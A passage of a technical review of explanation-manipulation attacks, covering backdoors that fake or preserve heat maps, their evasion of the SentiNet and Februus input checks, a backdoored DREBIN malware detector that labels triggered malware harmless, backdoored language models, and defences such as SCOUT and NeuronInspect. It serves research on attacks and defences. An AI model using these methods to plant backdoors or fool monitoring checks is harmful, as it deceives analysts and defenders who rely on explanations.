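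The method is still weak as a lock. With plain gradients, the share of ordinary images with a false map ranged from 45% to 66%, so many users without the key would still see a usable explanation. A serious version would also need a trigger that, unlike a popular photo filter, nobody could guess or apply by chance.

### One trigger and four triggers on small pictures

Noppel and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 because they consider its 32 × 32-pixel pictures harder to manipulate than larger ones. Their ResNet20 classified 91.9% of the test pictures correctly before the attack. The trigger was a white square with a black border, which covered 1.6% of the picture, and the target explanation was a bright square.

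The table shows results for models trained with mean squared error, including a dual attack that uses the same trigger and target and changes the prediction to "automobile". For clean pictures, the distance is between the manipulated model's maps and the original model's. For triggered pictures, it is between the manipulated model's maps and the bright square.

| Explanation method | Attack | Accuracy on clean pictures | Distance, clean pictures | Distance, triggered pictures | Accuracy or attack success with the trigger |
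|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Prediction-preserving | 91.7% | 0.603 | 0.120 | 81.6% accuracy |
| Grad-CAM | Prediction-preserving | 91.6% | 0.097 | 0.043 | 89.3% accuracy |
| Propagation | Prediction-preserving | 91.3% | 0.114 | 0.057 | 88.8% accuracy |
| Gradients | Dual | 91.7% | 0.502 | 0.031 | 100% success |
| Grad-CAM | Dual | 91.7% | 0.041 | 0.029 | 100% success |
| Propagation | Dual | 91.7% | 0.048 | 0.029 | 100% success |

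Without the trigger, the prediction-preserving attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the trigger, accuracy fell by about ten points for the model attacked through its gradients and by about three for the other two. The square itself may account for part of this drop, but the results do not include the original model's accuracy on pictures with the square. Its effect is probably small, since a four-by-four-pixel square in a corner rarely hides the object.

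This attack may reduce accuracy because the prediction still has to depend on the picture while the map must always be the same. In networks where only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the activation maps, the class score is, apart from constants, the average over the grid of the same weighted sum that Grad-CAM displays. If the map is always a bright square in one place, the evidence for "dog" in one picture and for "ship" in another has to pass through the same few cells. The dual attack avoids this conflict because the prediction and the map are both constant, so the network can ignore everything except the trigger. This may be why its distances are smaller in every row, even for clean pictures.

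On clean pictures, the manipulated model's gradient maps differed from the original model's much more than the other maps did. Noppel and colleagues show an example with a distance of 0.649 and consider the two models' maps visually identical. Gradient maps are speckled, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison penalises specks that move only slightly. The distance between the maps of two ordinary models trained separately would be a useful baseline, since their specks would not coincide either.

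The next experiment put four triggers into one model: a pink square, a green triangle, a red circle and a blue cross, each in the top left corner. Each produced a map of the corresponding shape. The largest covered 24 pixels and the smallest 13. Accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 91.9% on clean pictures and from 84.6% to 91.2% on triggered ones. An attacker can therefore store several false explanations in one small network and choose among them later.

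Noppel and colleagues describe the four-trigger attack as working almost flawlessly on visual inspection. Their examples fit that description, but they come from models trained with mean squared error. One of the models trained with structural dissimilarity did not learn the attack. Its gradient maps had distances of between 0.486 and 0.504 to the four target shapes, and 0.5 on this measure means no structural similarity. The same model had the highest accuracy on triggered pictures, about 91%, apparently because it had not learned to change its maps.

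The same thing happened on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, where the original network was 98.4% accurate. The gradient model trained with structural dissimilarity was still 98.1% accurate on triggered signs, but its explanations were at a distance of 0.497 from the target. The other five models' explanations came much closer to the target, with accuracies between 96.1% and 98.0%. Noppel and colleagues conclude that the backdoor reliably deceives all three explanation methods on the traffic signs, but for gradients this is true only if the attacker chooses a suitable distance measure.

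### Success rates or average distances

The two groups of researchers disagree about whether to report success rates or average distances. Heo, Joo and Moon introduced the fooling success rate in 2019 and used the same threshold for all networks and explanation methods. Fang and Choromanska's thresholds vary.

In Fang and Choromanska's tests on plain gradients, the non-targeted attack succeeded on 59.6% of images with VGG19 and 47.1% with ResNet50. The lower rate may reflect a stricter test, because the threshold was 0.35 for VGG19 and 0.2 for ResNet50, whose loss also summed over more cells. In the targeted attack, ResNet50 had the more lenient threshold (0.3 against 0.25) and the attack still succeeded far less often than on VGG19, so ResNet50 was harder to fool in that case.

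Averages also do not show how often the attack fails, which matters because an attacker usually cares about one particular input. For Grad-CAM, the false maps in the single-trigger attack had an average distance of 0.043, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Noppel's thesis adds that 95% of the maps were within 0.050 of the target. Some of the remaining 5% must be at distances above 0.5 for the standard deviation to be so large, so the attack occasionally missed by a wide margin.

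Noppel and colleagues also show the map at the 95th percentile, where 95% of the false maps are at least as close to the target. This is a good compromise because it lets readers judge an almost-worst case. For gradients, the distance at that point was 0.191, and the square is still recognisable. Neither group asked people who did not know about the attack whether the false maps convinced them.

Noppel and colleagues call Fang and Choromanska's attack a preliminary variant of their own and say that they significantly surpass it. Their attacks do have a wider range, since they can also change predictions and preserve explanations. It is hard to say whether their prediction-preserving attack works better, because the two groups used different images, networks, triggers and measures of success, and Fang and Choromanska's networks and images were considerably larger.

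### Changing the prediction as well

Noppel and colleagues tested the dual attack with three kinds of target explanation, using the same trigger and attacker's class as above. The attack success rate was between 99.4% and 100% in all 18 combinations of target, explanation method and distance measure. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 91.0% and 92.1%.

The bright square is the simplest target, but an analyst would notice a perfect square on a photograph. The second target is a fixed random pattern of 8 × 8 cells, enlarged to the size of the picture. It looks like a blurry heat map unrelated to the object. It is meant to make the analyst think the explanation method has failed and leave the picture out of the analysis.

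For Grad-CAM and propagation, the distance to the random pattern was at most 0.001, compared with about 0.03 for the square. The resolution of the maps probably explains the difference. Both methods compute a coarse grid and enlarge it, which is also how the random pattern was made, but a coarse grid cannot reproduce the square's sharp edges. Gradient maps were further from the random pattern, at 0.091 for the model trained with squared error. They consist of scattered specks, which do not easily form the pattern's large, continuous areas.

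The third target is the inverse of the original map, so the map must again vary with the picture, although the prediction does not. The distances to the target were far larger than in the other experiments. For models trained with squared error, they were 1.042 for gradients, 1.149 for Grad-CAM and 1.164 for propagation. Noppel and colleagues attribute this to the large area that an inversion changes. From visual inspection, they report that the attacks on Grad-CAM and propagation worked well, but that the attack on gradients did not reliably reach its target.

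The size of the area cannot be the whole explanation, because a map that matched its target over a large area would still be close to it. On the standardised scale, an unchanged map has a distance of 4 from its inverse, so the attack clearly moved the Grad-CAM maps. But a distance of 1.149 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.43 with the target, a rather loose match.

The distance of 1.149 may instead come from the scaling. In Noppel's thesis, the target is 1 minus the original map. If the software adds this 1 after standardising the map, even a perfect inversion has a distance of 1, and a distance of 1.149 would mean a correlation of about 0.93. The separate models trained with structural dissimilarity seem to have matched the target well for two of the methods, with distances of 0.104 for Grad-CAM and 0.135 for propagation. The distance for gradients was 0.498, which fits the visual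 impression that this attack failed.

### Harmless features for malicious apps

It is easier to fake convincing evidence in a short list of features than in a heat map. Noppel and colleagues tested this on DREBIN, a method and dataset for detecting Android malware. DREBIN describes an app by features such as the permissions it requests, the functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. The detector reads these from the app's files without running the app.

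The dataset contained 129,728 apps, of which 12,735 were malicious. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, because a real detector must classify apps newer than its training data. They used plain gradients as the explanation method, since Grad-CAM needs a spatial layout that a list of app features lacks. They assumed that an analyst would read the ten most relevant features. They averaged the results over ten runs of the attack.

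An attacker who modifies malware has to keep it working, which rules out many changes. Adding URLs does not break the app, because it does not have to use them and they do not have to exist. The trigger was the ten URLs that occurred least often in the training data. They had to come from the training data because the detector ignores any URL outside its fixed list of features. The target explanation was the ten most common features of harmless apps.

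The backdoored detector classified all malicious apps with the trigger URLs as harmless. On average, 99.9% of the ten target features appeared in the displayed top ten. The original detector gave almost the same results with and without the URLs. For apps without the trigger, the backdoored and original detectors agreed on 88.3% of the top ten features.

The F1 score, the usual summary figure for such a detector, combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware it finds. The score fell only from 0.679 to 0.672 on apps without the trigger, but was 0.001 on apps with it.

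On ordinary apps, the F1 score stayed stable, but precision fell from 0.659 to 0.574 and recall rose from 0.700 to 0.810. Lower precision with higher recall means that the detector raises more alarms, both true and false. Out of 100 alarms, about 43 would be false instead of 34. This appears to contradict Noppel and colleagues, who say that the backdoored models lean towards "harmless" because fine-tuning labels the triggered malware as harmless. An operator who replaced a familiar detector with this one could notice the change despite the normal F1 score.

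Without the trigger, the top ten features an analyst would see for one malicious app in the test included permission to draw windows over other apps, permission to read the phone's state, and a call that runs system commands. With the trigger, the list included network access, external storage use, and the standard entries that let an app start from the home screen. Three features appeared on both lists, since harmless and malicious apps have much in common.

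An explanation-preserving attack would have kept the first list, which contradicts the verdict "harmless". A list of app features names the evidence, while a heat map shows only where it is, and a highlight on the main object seems reasonable for almost any class.

The fixed target could make the attack easier to notice, because practically every triggered app receives the same list of ten features. One such list looks ordinary because the features are so common, but the same list for a series of unrelated apps might look suspicious. Using several triggers with different lists, as with the four shapes on CIFAR-10, would reduce this risk, but the malware experiment used only one trigger.

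## Triggers that hide from explanation-based input checks

The false explanations described so far would mislead human readers. Several defences also use heat maps to screen each input automatically before anyone acts on the model's prediction. An explanation-preserving backdoor threatens these defences because a picture with the trigger gets the heat map that a clean picture would get.

### How SentiNet and Februus screen a picture

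Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino designed SentiNet to find triggers without knowing their shape, colour or position. It accepts or rejects each input in four steps, which Noppel and colleagues describe as class proposal, mask generation, test generation and boundary analysis.

Class proposal collects the classes that the picture might belong to. One is the model's prediction for the whole picture. To find others, SentiNet divides the picture into segments, has the model classify each one, and keeps the classes of the k segments with the highest confidence. In Noppel's illustration, the candidates are "automobile", "dog" and "cat".

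To generate masks, SentiNet runs Grad-CAM once for each candidate class and keeps every pixel whose relevance is at least 15% of that map's maximum. It then combines the masks into one and cuts that region out of the picture as the suspected trigger. It also fills the same outline with random noise to make a second patch, the "inert pattern".

In test generation, SentiNet pastes both patches onto pictures that the defender knows to be clean. With the cut-out, it measures the fooling rate, which is how often the model makes the suspicious prediction on these pictures. With the noise patch, it measures the model's average confidence, because any large patch disturbs a classifier by covering things up. If confidence stays high under the noise, the patch hides little, and a high fooling rate must come from what the cut-out contains. In Noppel's illustration, the model classifies all three clean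 pictures as "automobile" when the cut-out is added, while its confidence under the noise patch is 0.89, 0.71 and 0.53.

Boundary analysis treats an input's fooling rate and average confidence as the coordinates of a point. The points for clean inputs form a cloud, and SentiNet rejects any input whose point lies outside it. It has to look for outliers because the defender has no examples of the trigger to learn from. With the 2,000 clean pictures used in the experiments below, the whole check requires 4,000 additional classifications per input.

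Februus, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, builds on SentiNet but cleans every input instead of trying to decide which ones are malicious. It first cuts out the region that Grad-CAM marks as most relevant. A generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images, then repaints the hole to match its surroundings, and the classifier receives only the repainted image. This removes any trigger that was in the region. When the region contains part of the object being classified, such as a dog, the repainting has to restore enough of it for the classifier to recognise the object.

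A threshold determines how much Februus removes. Removing more catches more triggers but destroys more ordinary content, which lowers accuracy. Noppel points out that this threshold is hard to choose without knowing the trigger, and that the defender also needs guaranteed clean data to train the repainting network.

Both defences assume that the heat map highlights the region responsible for the prediction, which is largely true for an ordinary backdoor. SentiNet also relies on the trigger working on any picture, as attackers design triggers to do. Neither defence has another way to locate the trigger, so if the heat map misses it, the later steps do not act on it.

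### The clean picture's map on a triggered picture

Noppel and colleagues trained explanation-preserving backdoors with the same CIFAR-10 pictures, ResNet20 network, trigger (a black-bordered white square) and target class ("automobile") as in their other attacks. The original model's accuracy was 91.9%. Both distances in the table are measured from the original model's explanation map of the clean picture.

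| Explanation method | Distance measure | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate | Distance, clean pictures | Distance, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Squared error | 91.6% | 100% | 0.393 | 0.612 |
| Grad-CAM | Squared error | 91.3% | 99.9% | 0.071 | 0.113 |
| Propagation | Squared error | 90.9% | 99.8% | 0.082 | 0.121 |
| Gradients | Structural | 91.9% | 100% | 0.140 | 0.197 |
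| Grad-CAM | Structural | 91.2% | 99.9% | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Propagation | Structural | 91.1% | 100% | 0.058 | 0.111 |

The backdoor lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point and changes the prediction for almost every triggered picture. For Grad-CAM, a squared error of 0.113 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.94 between the displayed map and the genuine one. Gradient maps again deviate the most, though Noppel and colleagues judge them very similar by eye. Much of the deviation is already present on clean pictures, so the trigger is not its only cause.

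The dual attack on Grad-CAM came closer to its target, a fixed square. Preserving the genuine map is harder because the network must still locate the dog while classifying the image as an automobile. The distances also vary considerably (standard deviation 0.18 for Grad-CAM), so the attack may fail to hide the trigger in a few images.

The attack worked even better on the German traffic signs, where the attacker's class was the 30 km/h limit. It had a 100% success rate on all six models. Their accuracy on clean signs was 96.6% to 97.8%, compared with 98.4% for the original network. With squared error, the Grad-CAM maps differed from the original model's maps by 0.029 without the trigger and 0.034 with it, so the trigger made almost no difference. Traffic signs usually fill the middle of the picture, which may make the genuine maps easier to reproduce.

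These distances measure how well the model imitates a genuine map, but not how much the imitation helps the attacker. Judging that requires knowing how a defence would have performed against an ordinary backdoor.

### SentiNet cuts out the wrong region

Noppel and colleagues ran SentiNet's steps on an ordinary backdoor and two explanation-preserving ones, one trained with squared error and the other with structural dissimilarity. Neither loss included anything specific to SentiNet. The table shows the results at SentiNet's usual threshold of 15%.

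| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Disguised, squared error | Disguised, structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of mask and trigger | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Distance between clean and triggered inputs' points | 0.833 | 0.450 | 0.424 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that separates these points | 99.4% | 61.2% | 65.0% |

The overlap, measured on all 10,000 test pictures, shows that the failure happens during mask generation. On a picture of a dog with the square in the corner, the ordinary backdoor's map leads SentiNet to the square, while the disguised backdoor's map leads it to the dog's head. SentiNet then pastes the dog's head onto thousands of clean pictures and correctly finds that it does not act like a trigger. Test generation and boundary analysis work as intended, but the patch they use does not contain the trigger.

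Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. Noppel and colleagues tried values from 15% to 55%, and the overlap for the disguised backdoors never exceeded 0.009. A higher threshold shrinks the mask, so 15% produced the largest masks they tested. With a much lower threshold, the mask would eventually include the corner, but also most of the rest of the picture.

For the ordinary backdoor, the overlap rises from 0.706 to 0.743 as the threshold goes from 15% to 35%, even though each map's mask shrinks. The score therefore probably depends on how much of the mask lies outside the trigger, so 0.706 does not mean that SentiNet missed 29% of the square.

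The second row of the table is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions P and Q through their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log(Q/M) )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, reaches its maximum of √(log 2), or 0.833, when the distributions do not overlap. The ordinary backdoor reaches this maximum, so its triggered inputs appear completely separate from the clean ones. For the disguised backdoors, the distance is about half the maximum. Some of that may be sampling noise, since two samples from the same distribution rarely match perfectly. Comparing two sets of clean inputs would show how much.

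Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaded SentiNet with a disguised trigger before Noppel and colleagues did. Noppel and colleagues' 2023 paper claims the first backdoor that controls prediction and explanation together, but Noppel's thesis credits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov with an explanation-preserving backdoor against SentiNet in 2021. The 2021 attack penalises the activation maps of the network's penultimate layer during training, which is a more direct way to control what Grad-CAM shows. The later method has the advantage of working on explanations that are not built from activation maps, such as plain gradients.

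### What SentiNet could still detect

The classifier in the last row of the table is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of points. Across the five thresholds, its accuracy was 58.8% to 63.1% for the backdoor trained with squared error and 56.2% to 65.0% for the other backdoor. All ten values are above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the disguise leaves a weak trace.

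The test sample is small, however. Noppel and colleagues report using 80% of 400 points for training and 20% for testing. That would leave 80 test points, but accuracies such as 59.4% are impossible with 80 points, since the nearest possible values are 58.75% (47/80) and 60% (48/80). All the reported values fit a test set of 160, which would be a fifth of 800 points, perhaps 400 for clean inputs and 400 for triggered ones. With 160 points, the 95% confidence interval around 61.2% runs from about 54% to 69%. With 80, it would run from about 51% to 72%. The ten results are also not independent if they come from the same pictures at different thresholds.

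The trace may come from the imperfect imitation. The maps for triggered pictures deviate slightly more from the genuine maps than those for clean pictures do, so their masks may differ slightly in size or shape. The pasted patches would then cover a different amount of the clean pictures, which would change both of SentiNet's measurements.

A real defender would probably do worse than 65%, because the support vector machine learned from labelled examples of triggered inputs, which SentiNet's users do not have. Even 65% accuracy would be of little use for screening single inputs if triggers are rare. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a classifier that is right 65% of the time on both clean and triggered inputs would raise about 350 false alarms per 1,000 inputs and have a 35% chance of missing the attack. A weak signal is more useful over many inputs, for example if a single customer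 repeatedly submits triggered pictures.

The trigger's position probably matters more. In these experiments the square was in the bottom-right corner, where a genuine heat map is usually dark. If an attacker instead puts a sticker on a traffic sign, the trigger is on the object itself. Preserving the genuine map would then highlight both the sticker and the sign, and SentiNet might cut out both and detect that the patch fools the model. The explanation-preserving attack therefore hides a trigger only where the genuine map is already dark. An attacker who needs the trigger on the object could use a dual attack, with a target map that is bright somewhere else. A person might find that map odd, but SentiNet does not check whether a map looks plausible.

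### Februus repaints the dog and leaves the trigger

Noppel and colleagues tested Februus on 2,500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. They set its threshold to 0.67 instead of the 0.7 its designers used for this dataset, because the lower value improved its performance.

| Backdoor | Accuracy before and after Februus | Attack success before and after Februus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% → 85.6% | 100% → 6.3% |
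| Disguised, squared error | 91.4% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Disguised, structural | 91.9% → 84.7% | 99.9% → 100% |

Februus works well against the ordinary backdoor, although some triggers seem to survive. After repainting, 6.3% of non-automobiles are classified as "automobile", compared with about 1.6% if the classification errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

Februus has no effect against the disguised backdoors. Its first step fails in the same way as SentiNet's mask generation. Grad-CAM marks the dog's head, so Februus removes the dog's head. The repainting network then fills the hole, and the classifier receives a picture with less of the dog and the square still in the corner. If anything, this removes evidence against the attacker's class.

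Februus also lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about seven percentage points for all three models, whether or not it stops the attack. An operator who measured only this drop would see nothing unusual, because the disguised models lose about as much accuracy as the ordinary one.

A small signal remains in the SentiNet result, but these figures contain no comparable signal for Februus. SentiNet compares how inputs behave, so it can in principle detect indirect differences, whereas Februus makes no comparison and either removes the trigger or does not.

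Both experiments test one trigger on small images, and both defences use the explanation method that the attacker trained against. The results show that a check based on Grad-CAM fails if the attacker has trained the model and guessed that the defender would use Grad-CAM, but they do not show that every explanation-based check fails.

### Xplain and the problem of decoys

Researchers have continued to propose using explanations to find triggers. In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) observe that existing methods can highlight the wrong patch. To address this, they modify integrated gradients and present the result as a tool for identifying images that contain triggers.

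Xplain adds noise to the points on the path from the baseline x′ to the input x, and includes the baseline a second time:

Integrated gradients: x′ + α(x − x′)

Xplain: x′ + α(x′ + α(x − x′ + x + ν ⊙ x))

Here α runs from 0 to 1, and ν is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise is meant to keep the model's output changing along the path, since gradients carry little information where the output is flat. The second baseline is meant to make the result depend less on the user's choice of baseline.

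The formula does not fully achieve this independence. Xplain keeps the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline it assigns zero attribution to black pixels, as integrated gradients does. With the same baseline, the path simplifies to α²(2 + ν) ⊙ x and ends at a noisy picture that is on average twice as bright as the input. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that Xplain satisfies completeness only in an adjusted form that uses the noisy picture's score. It therefore lacks the property that limited what the attacker could do in the constructed examples.

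On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Xplain did best among five related methods in all twelve comparisons, across four measures of explanation quality and three networks. The tests with triggers are more relevant here. Kumari and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled pictures with a harmless decoy patch, and on wrongly labelled pictures with both the decoy and a true trigger. With small patches, the decoy alone caused the wrong prediction in 0.02% of cases and the true trigger in 98.35%. In another test, two patches together succeeded in 98.9% of cases, but each alone succeeded in at most 3.4%.

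According to Kumari and colleagues, the other four methods gave the decoys too much relevance, while Xplain identified the patches that mattered. They support this with example maps and general observations, but do not report how often Xplain found the trigger or how many false alarms a defender should expect, so its value as an input check is hard to estimate.

The decoys are meant to mislead explanations, but they are a much weaker attempt than training the model to produce false ones. Kumari and colleagues assume an attacker who can add data to the training set but takes no part in training, so the loss has no term that rewards false explanation maps. Xplain has therefore not been tested on a model trained to falsify its explanations or those from Grad-CAM or gradients.

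### SCOUT checks the training texts

In text classification, the features are tokens (words or parts of words), and a trigger can be a single word. AttDef (2023) applies the idea behind SentiNet to text fairly directly. When an input arrives, it uses relevance propagation to find tokens that contribute disproportionately to the prediction. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) instead uses explanations to clean the training data before fine-tuning.

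SCOUT first trains a small temporary model, the probe, on part of the suspicious data. For each text x with the class c under examination, it removes one word w at a time and records how far the score for c falls:

S(w, x, c) = f_c(x) − f_c(x without w)

SCOUT then averages this value over all texts of class c that contain w. Words whose average lies above a chosen percentile become trigger candidates. SCOUT deletes every text of class c that contains a candidate, discards the probe, and trains the real model on the remaining data. In the experiments, SCOUT took 19% to 32% longer than fine-tuning without a defence. It requires a target class, so a defender who does not know which class the attacker chose would have to examine several.

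Averaging explanations over many texts can reveal triggers that are easy to miss in a single explanation. A word such as "fever" is unremarkable in any one medical record, but if it consistently pushes the model towards a diagnosis of hypertension, as in one of the attacks that Afane and colleagues devised, its average influence will stand out. On DistilBERT, a small language model, this attack succeeded in 94.2% of cases without a defence and 31.4% after cleaning with SCOUT.

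SCOUT's results vary widely. In tests of the model MobileBERT on film-review sentences, SCOUT reduced the success rate of a trigger sentence from 100% to 0%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the success rate fell only from 99.5% to 66.7%. Afane and colleagues' results also include exceptions to their claim that SCOUT consistently outperforms the defences they compared it with. For example, against rare trigger words in the film reviews, an older defence called ONION reduced MobileBERT's attack success to 4.6%, while SCOUT reduced it to 7.6%.

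Writing-style triggers are predictably difficult for a method that removes one word at a time, because a style doesn't depend on any single word and the rest of the text still carries the trigger after each removal. Two trigger words that are each sufficient alone would create the same problem, as with occlusion in images.

Afane and colleagues did not test SCOUT against triggers trained to deceive an explanation, and they name adaptive adversaries as a subject for future research. This omission is less serious than it would be for SentiNet, because the defender trains the probe. An attacker who only supplies poisoned texts can influence the parameters that produce the explanation only through the data. However, SCOUT does not protect someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor, and the data it would need to examine may not be available.

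### NeuronInspect looks for traces in the model

An explanation-based check can also examine the finished model. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) do this in *NeuronInspect*, using only clean pictures and without trying to reconstruct the trigger. They argue that SentiNet detects backdoors too late because it needs a triggered input. This overstates the problem, since a working check can reject that input before it does harm, but finding the backdoor before deployment would be better.

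NeuronInspect computes a gradient map for every class, not just the predicted one, on a set of clean pictures. A class with a backdoor should have an unusual map even when the trigger is absent, because the network is always sensitive to the place where the trigger would appear. Huang and colleagues look for maps that highlight a small area, have few abrupt changes, and stay nearly the same from picture to picture. They combine these properties into one score per class and flag a class if its score is unusually low. The anomaly index is the score's distance from the median divided by the typical deviation among classes, and a value above 2 counts as a detection.

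On German traffic signs, the index was 1.34 for a clean model and ranged from 3.04 to 4.03 for 20 backdoored models with square triggers between 6 and 14 pixels wide. NeuronInspect identified the correct class for all 20. The check took 54 seconds, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct a trigger for every class. On handwritten digits, a clean model scored 1.77, close to the threshold. Only one clean model was tested for each dataset, which is too few to estimate reliably how often NeuronInspect would raise a false alarm.

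Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect only on ordinary backdoors. An explanation-aware backdoor should be harder for it to find, because training keeps the maps of clean pictures close to the original model's. But the training loss compares only the maps for the predicted class. A clean picture of a dog must produce a normal map for "dog", but nothing in the loss directly controls its map for "automobile", which NeuronInspect would also examine, so the basic attack might leave a trace there. An attacker who expected this inspection could add the other classes' maps to the loss, which would require more computation and might reduce accuracy.

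## Joint attacks crafted for a single input, and their combination with backdoors

An attacker can also deceive a classifier and its explanation method by changing a single input, without touching the model. Searching the model for traces of a backdoor, as NeuronInspect does, cannot help against such an attack. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by calculation, to make a classifier err. Ordinary adversarial examples usually disturb the heat map too, so some researchers proposed using heat maps to detect them. A joint attack calculates the alteration so that the classifier errs and the heat map looks the way the attacker wants.

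### Changing the picture instead of the parameters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, describe a joint attack that they call ADV². It starts from a clean picture x*, a target class t and a target map r, and searches for a picture x that minimises

CE(x, t; θ) + λ · ‖h(x; θ) − r‖²

subject to |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The two terms are nearly the same as in the backdoor loss, but the optimisation changes x and keeps the parameters θ fixed. The limit ε on the change to each pixel was 0.031, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size is about 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness and is hard to see.

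Each step of the attack calculates how changing each pixel value would affect the objective, shifts the values slightly to lower it, and pulls back any value that has crossed the limit. The attack takes 800 to 1,200 steps and requires full knowledge of the network and the explanation method. For the first few hundred steps, it targets only the prediction, because pursuing both goals from the start proved inefficient. ReLU causes the same difficulty as in backdoor training, so Zhang and colleagues replace its slope with a smooth approximation during backpropagation.

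They attacked four explanation methods. The first was plain gradients. The second was class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which takes its weights directly from the network's final linear layer. The third, RTS, trains a second neural network to predict the map in one pass. The fourth, MASK, searches each picture for a small region that lowers the class score when replaced with noise.

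MASK runs its own optimisation for every picture, so it has no formula that the attacker could differentiate. The attack therefore alternates between improving an estimate of the mask and changing the picture, accounting for how each change will affect the mask. Every 50 rounds, it replaces the estimate with MASK's real output.

The classifiers were ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, two large networks for ImageNet photographs. For each network, the researchers chose 1,000 pictures that it classified correctly and paired each picture with a random wrong class. The target map was the clean picture's own map, as in an explanation-preserving backdoor. The table gives the average difference per pixel from that map, with ResNet-50 first.

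| Explanation method | Success rate of the joint attack | Map distance, ordinary adversarial example | Map distance, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 100% / 100% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.09 |

Adding the second objective barely lowers the attack's success rate, which was 100% for ordinary adversarial examples. In a separate test on Grad-CAM, the joint attack also succeeded every time and reduced the map distance from 0.22 to 0.07. Against a skin-lesion classifier that placed second in a 2018 competition, the distances were 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for ordinary adversarial examples.

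Zhang and colleagues also reduce each map to its bright region, then divide the area shared by the clean and attacked regions by the total area they cover. They call a map plausible if this ratio exceeds 0.5, a threshold borrowed from object detection. The average ratio exceeded 0.5 for every method and 0.9 for RTS. The 0.5 threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share two thirds of their area.

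Checks that don't use explanations can still detect the perturbation when the heat map stays close to the clean one. Feature squeezing compares the model's prediction for a picture with its prediction for a simplified copy, such as a smoothed one. With smoothing, it detected 97.3% of the ordinary adversarial examples and about 99% of the joint ones aimed at MASK and RTS. When the attacker added the smoothing to the attack's objective, the detection rate fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS, and the maps remained about as close to the clean ones as before.

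### The gap between prediction and interpretation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a "prediction-interpretation gap". They argue that an explanation describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can control the prediction and the explanation separately, even though a different prediction ought to have a different explanation. To test this, they combined random target classes with random target maps, each showing a bright rectangle or circle somewhere in the picture. The predictions changed in 99% to 100% of cases. The CAM maps were at a distance of 0.04 from the random target and 0.50 from the clean map. The result was less clear with plain gradients, where the distances were 0.10 and 0.16.

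They suspect that the gap exists because each method captures a single aspect of the network, such as its gradients or its late activation maps, so the attacker has to keep only that aspect looking normal. If so, an input crafted against one method should not fool another, and the results mostly agree. For inputs crafted against plain gradients, the CAM maps were at a distance of 0.24 from the clean ones, no closer than those of ordinary adversarial examples, at 0.22. However, inputs crafted against CAM reduced the distance for RTS from 0.22 to 0.13 and for MASK from 0.28 to 0.18, so attacks can partly transfer between methods.

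For integrated gradients, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the attack. Because of completeness, raising the score for class t must change the relevances for t by at least as much in total:

f_t(x; θ) − f_t(x*; θ) ≤ Σᵢ | h(x; θ)ᵢ − h(x*; θ)ᵢ |

This limit restricts the attacker less than it seems. Both maps in the formula explain the same class, but an analyst would see a map for "dog" on the clean picture and one for "automobile" on the altered picture. If the network gives each of these predictions a probability near 1, and gives both classes a probability near 0 on the baseline, the values in each map add up to about 1, so completeness does not force the maps to differ.

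Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may be loose, but they extend the argument to other gradient-based methods. The argument does not hold for plain gradients, because plain gradient maps do not satisfy completeness, as the hand-built switch illustrates.

Their proposed remedy is to train the explanation method against the attack. Adversarial interpretation distillation, as they call it, alternates between the normal training of RTS and minimising

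−‖g(x) − g(A(x))‖₁

where g(x) is the RTS map and A(x) is the version of x that the joint attack produces. Because of the minus sign, training rewards RTS for giving the clean and the attacked picture different maps. The classifier stays as it is and still makes the mistake, but the map should now reflect it.

In the published examples, once RTS was retrained, the attack could no longer make it reproduce the clean map, and maps of unaltered pictures hardly changed. Retraining suits RTS because it has its own parameters. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM have none, so a defender would have to retrain the classifier instead, as explanation-aware adversarial training does. Someone who receives only the attacked picture also has no clean map for comparison, so they would notice the changed map only if it looked odd by itself.

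### Patches that work on many pictures

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, change only a visible patch in a corner of the image but let its pixels take any value. Their objective adds a penalty for the share of the Grad-CAM map that falls on the patch. Because the attacker changes nothing outside the patch, the patch must cause the wrong prediction, and a map that does not highlight it is demonstrably misleading.

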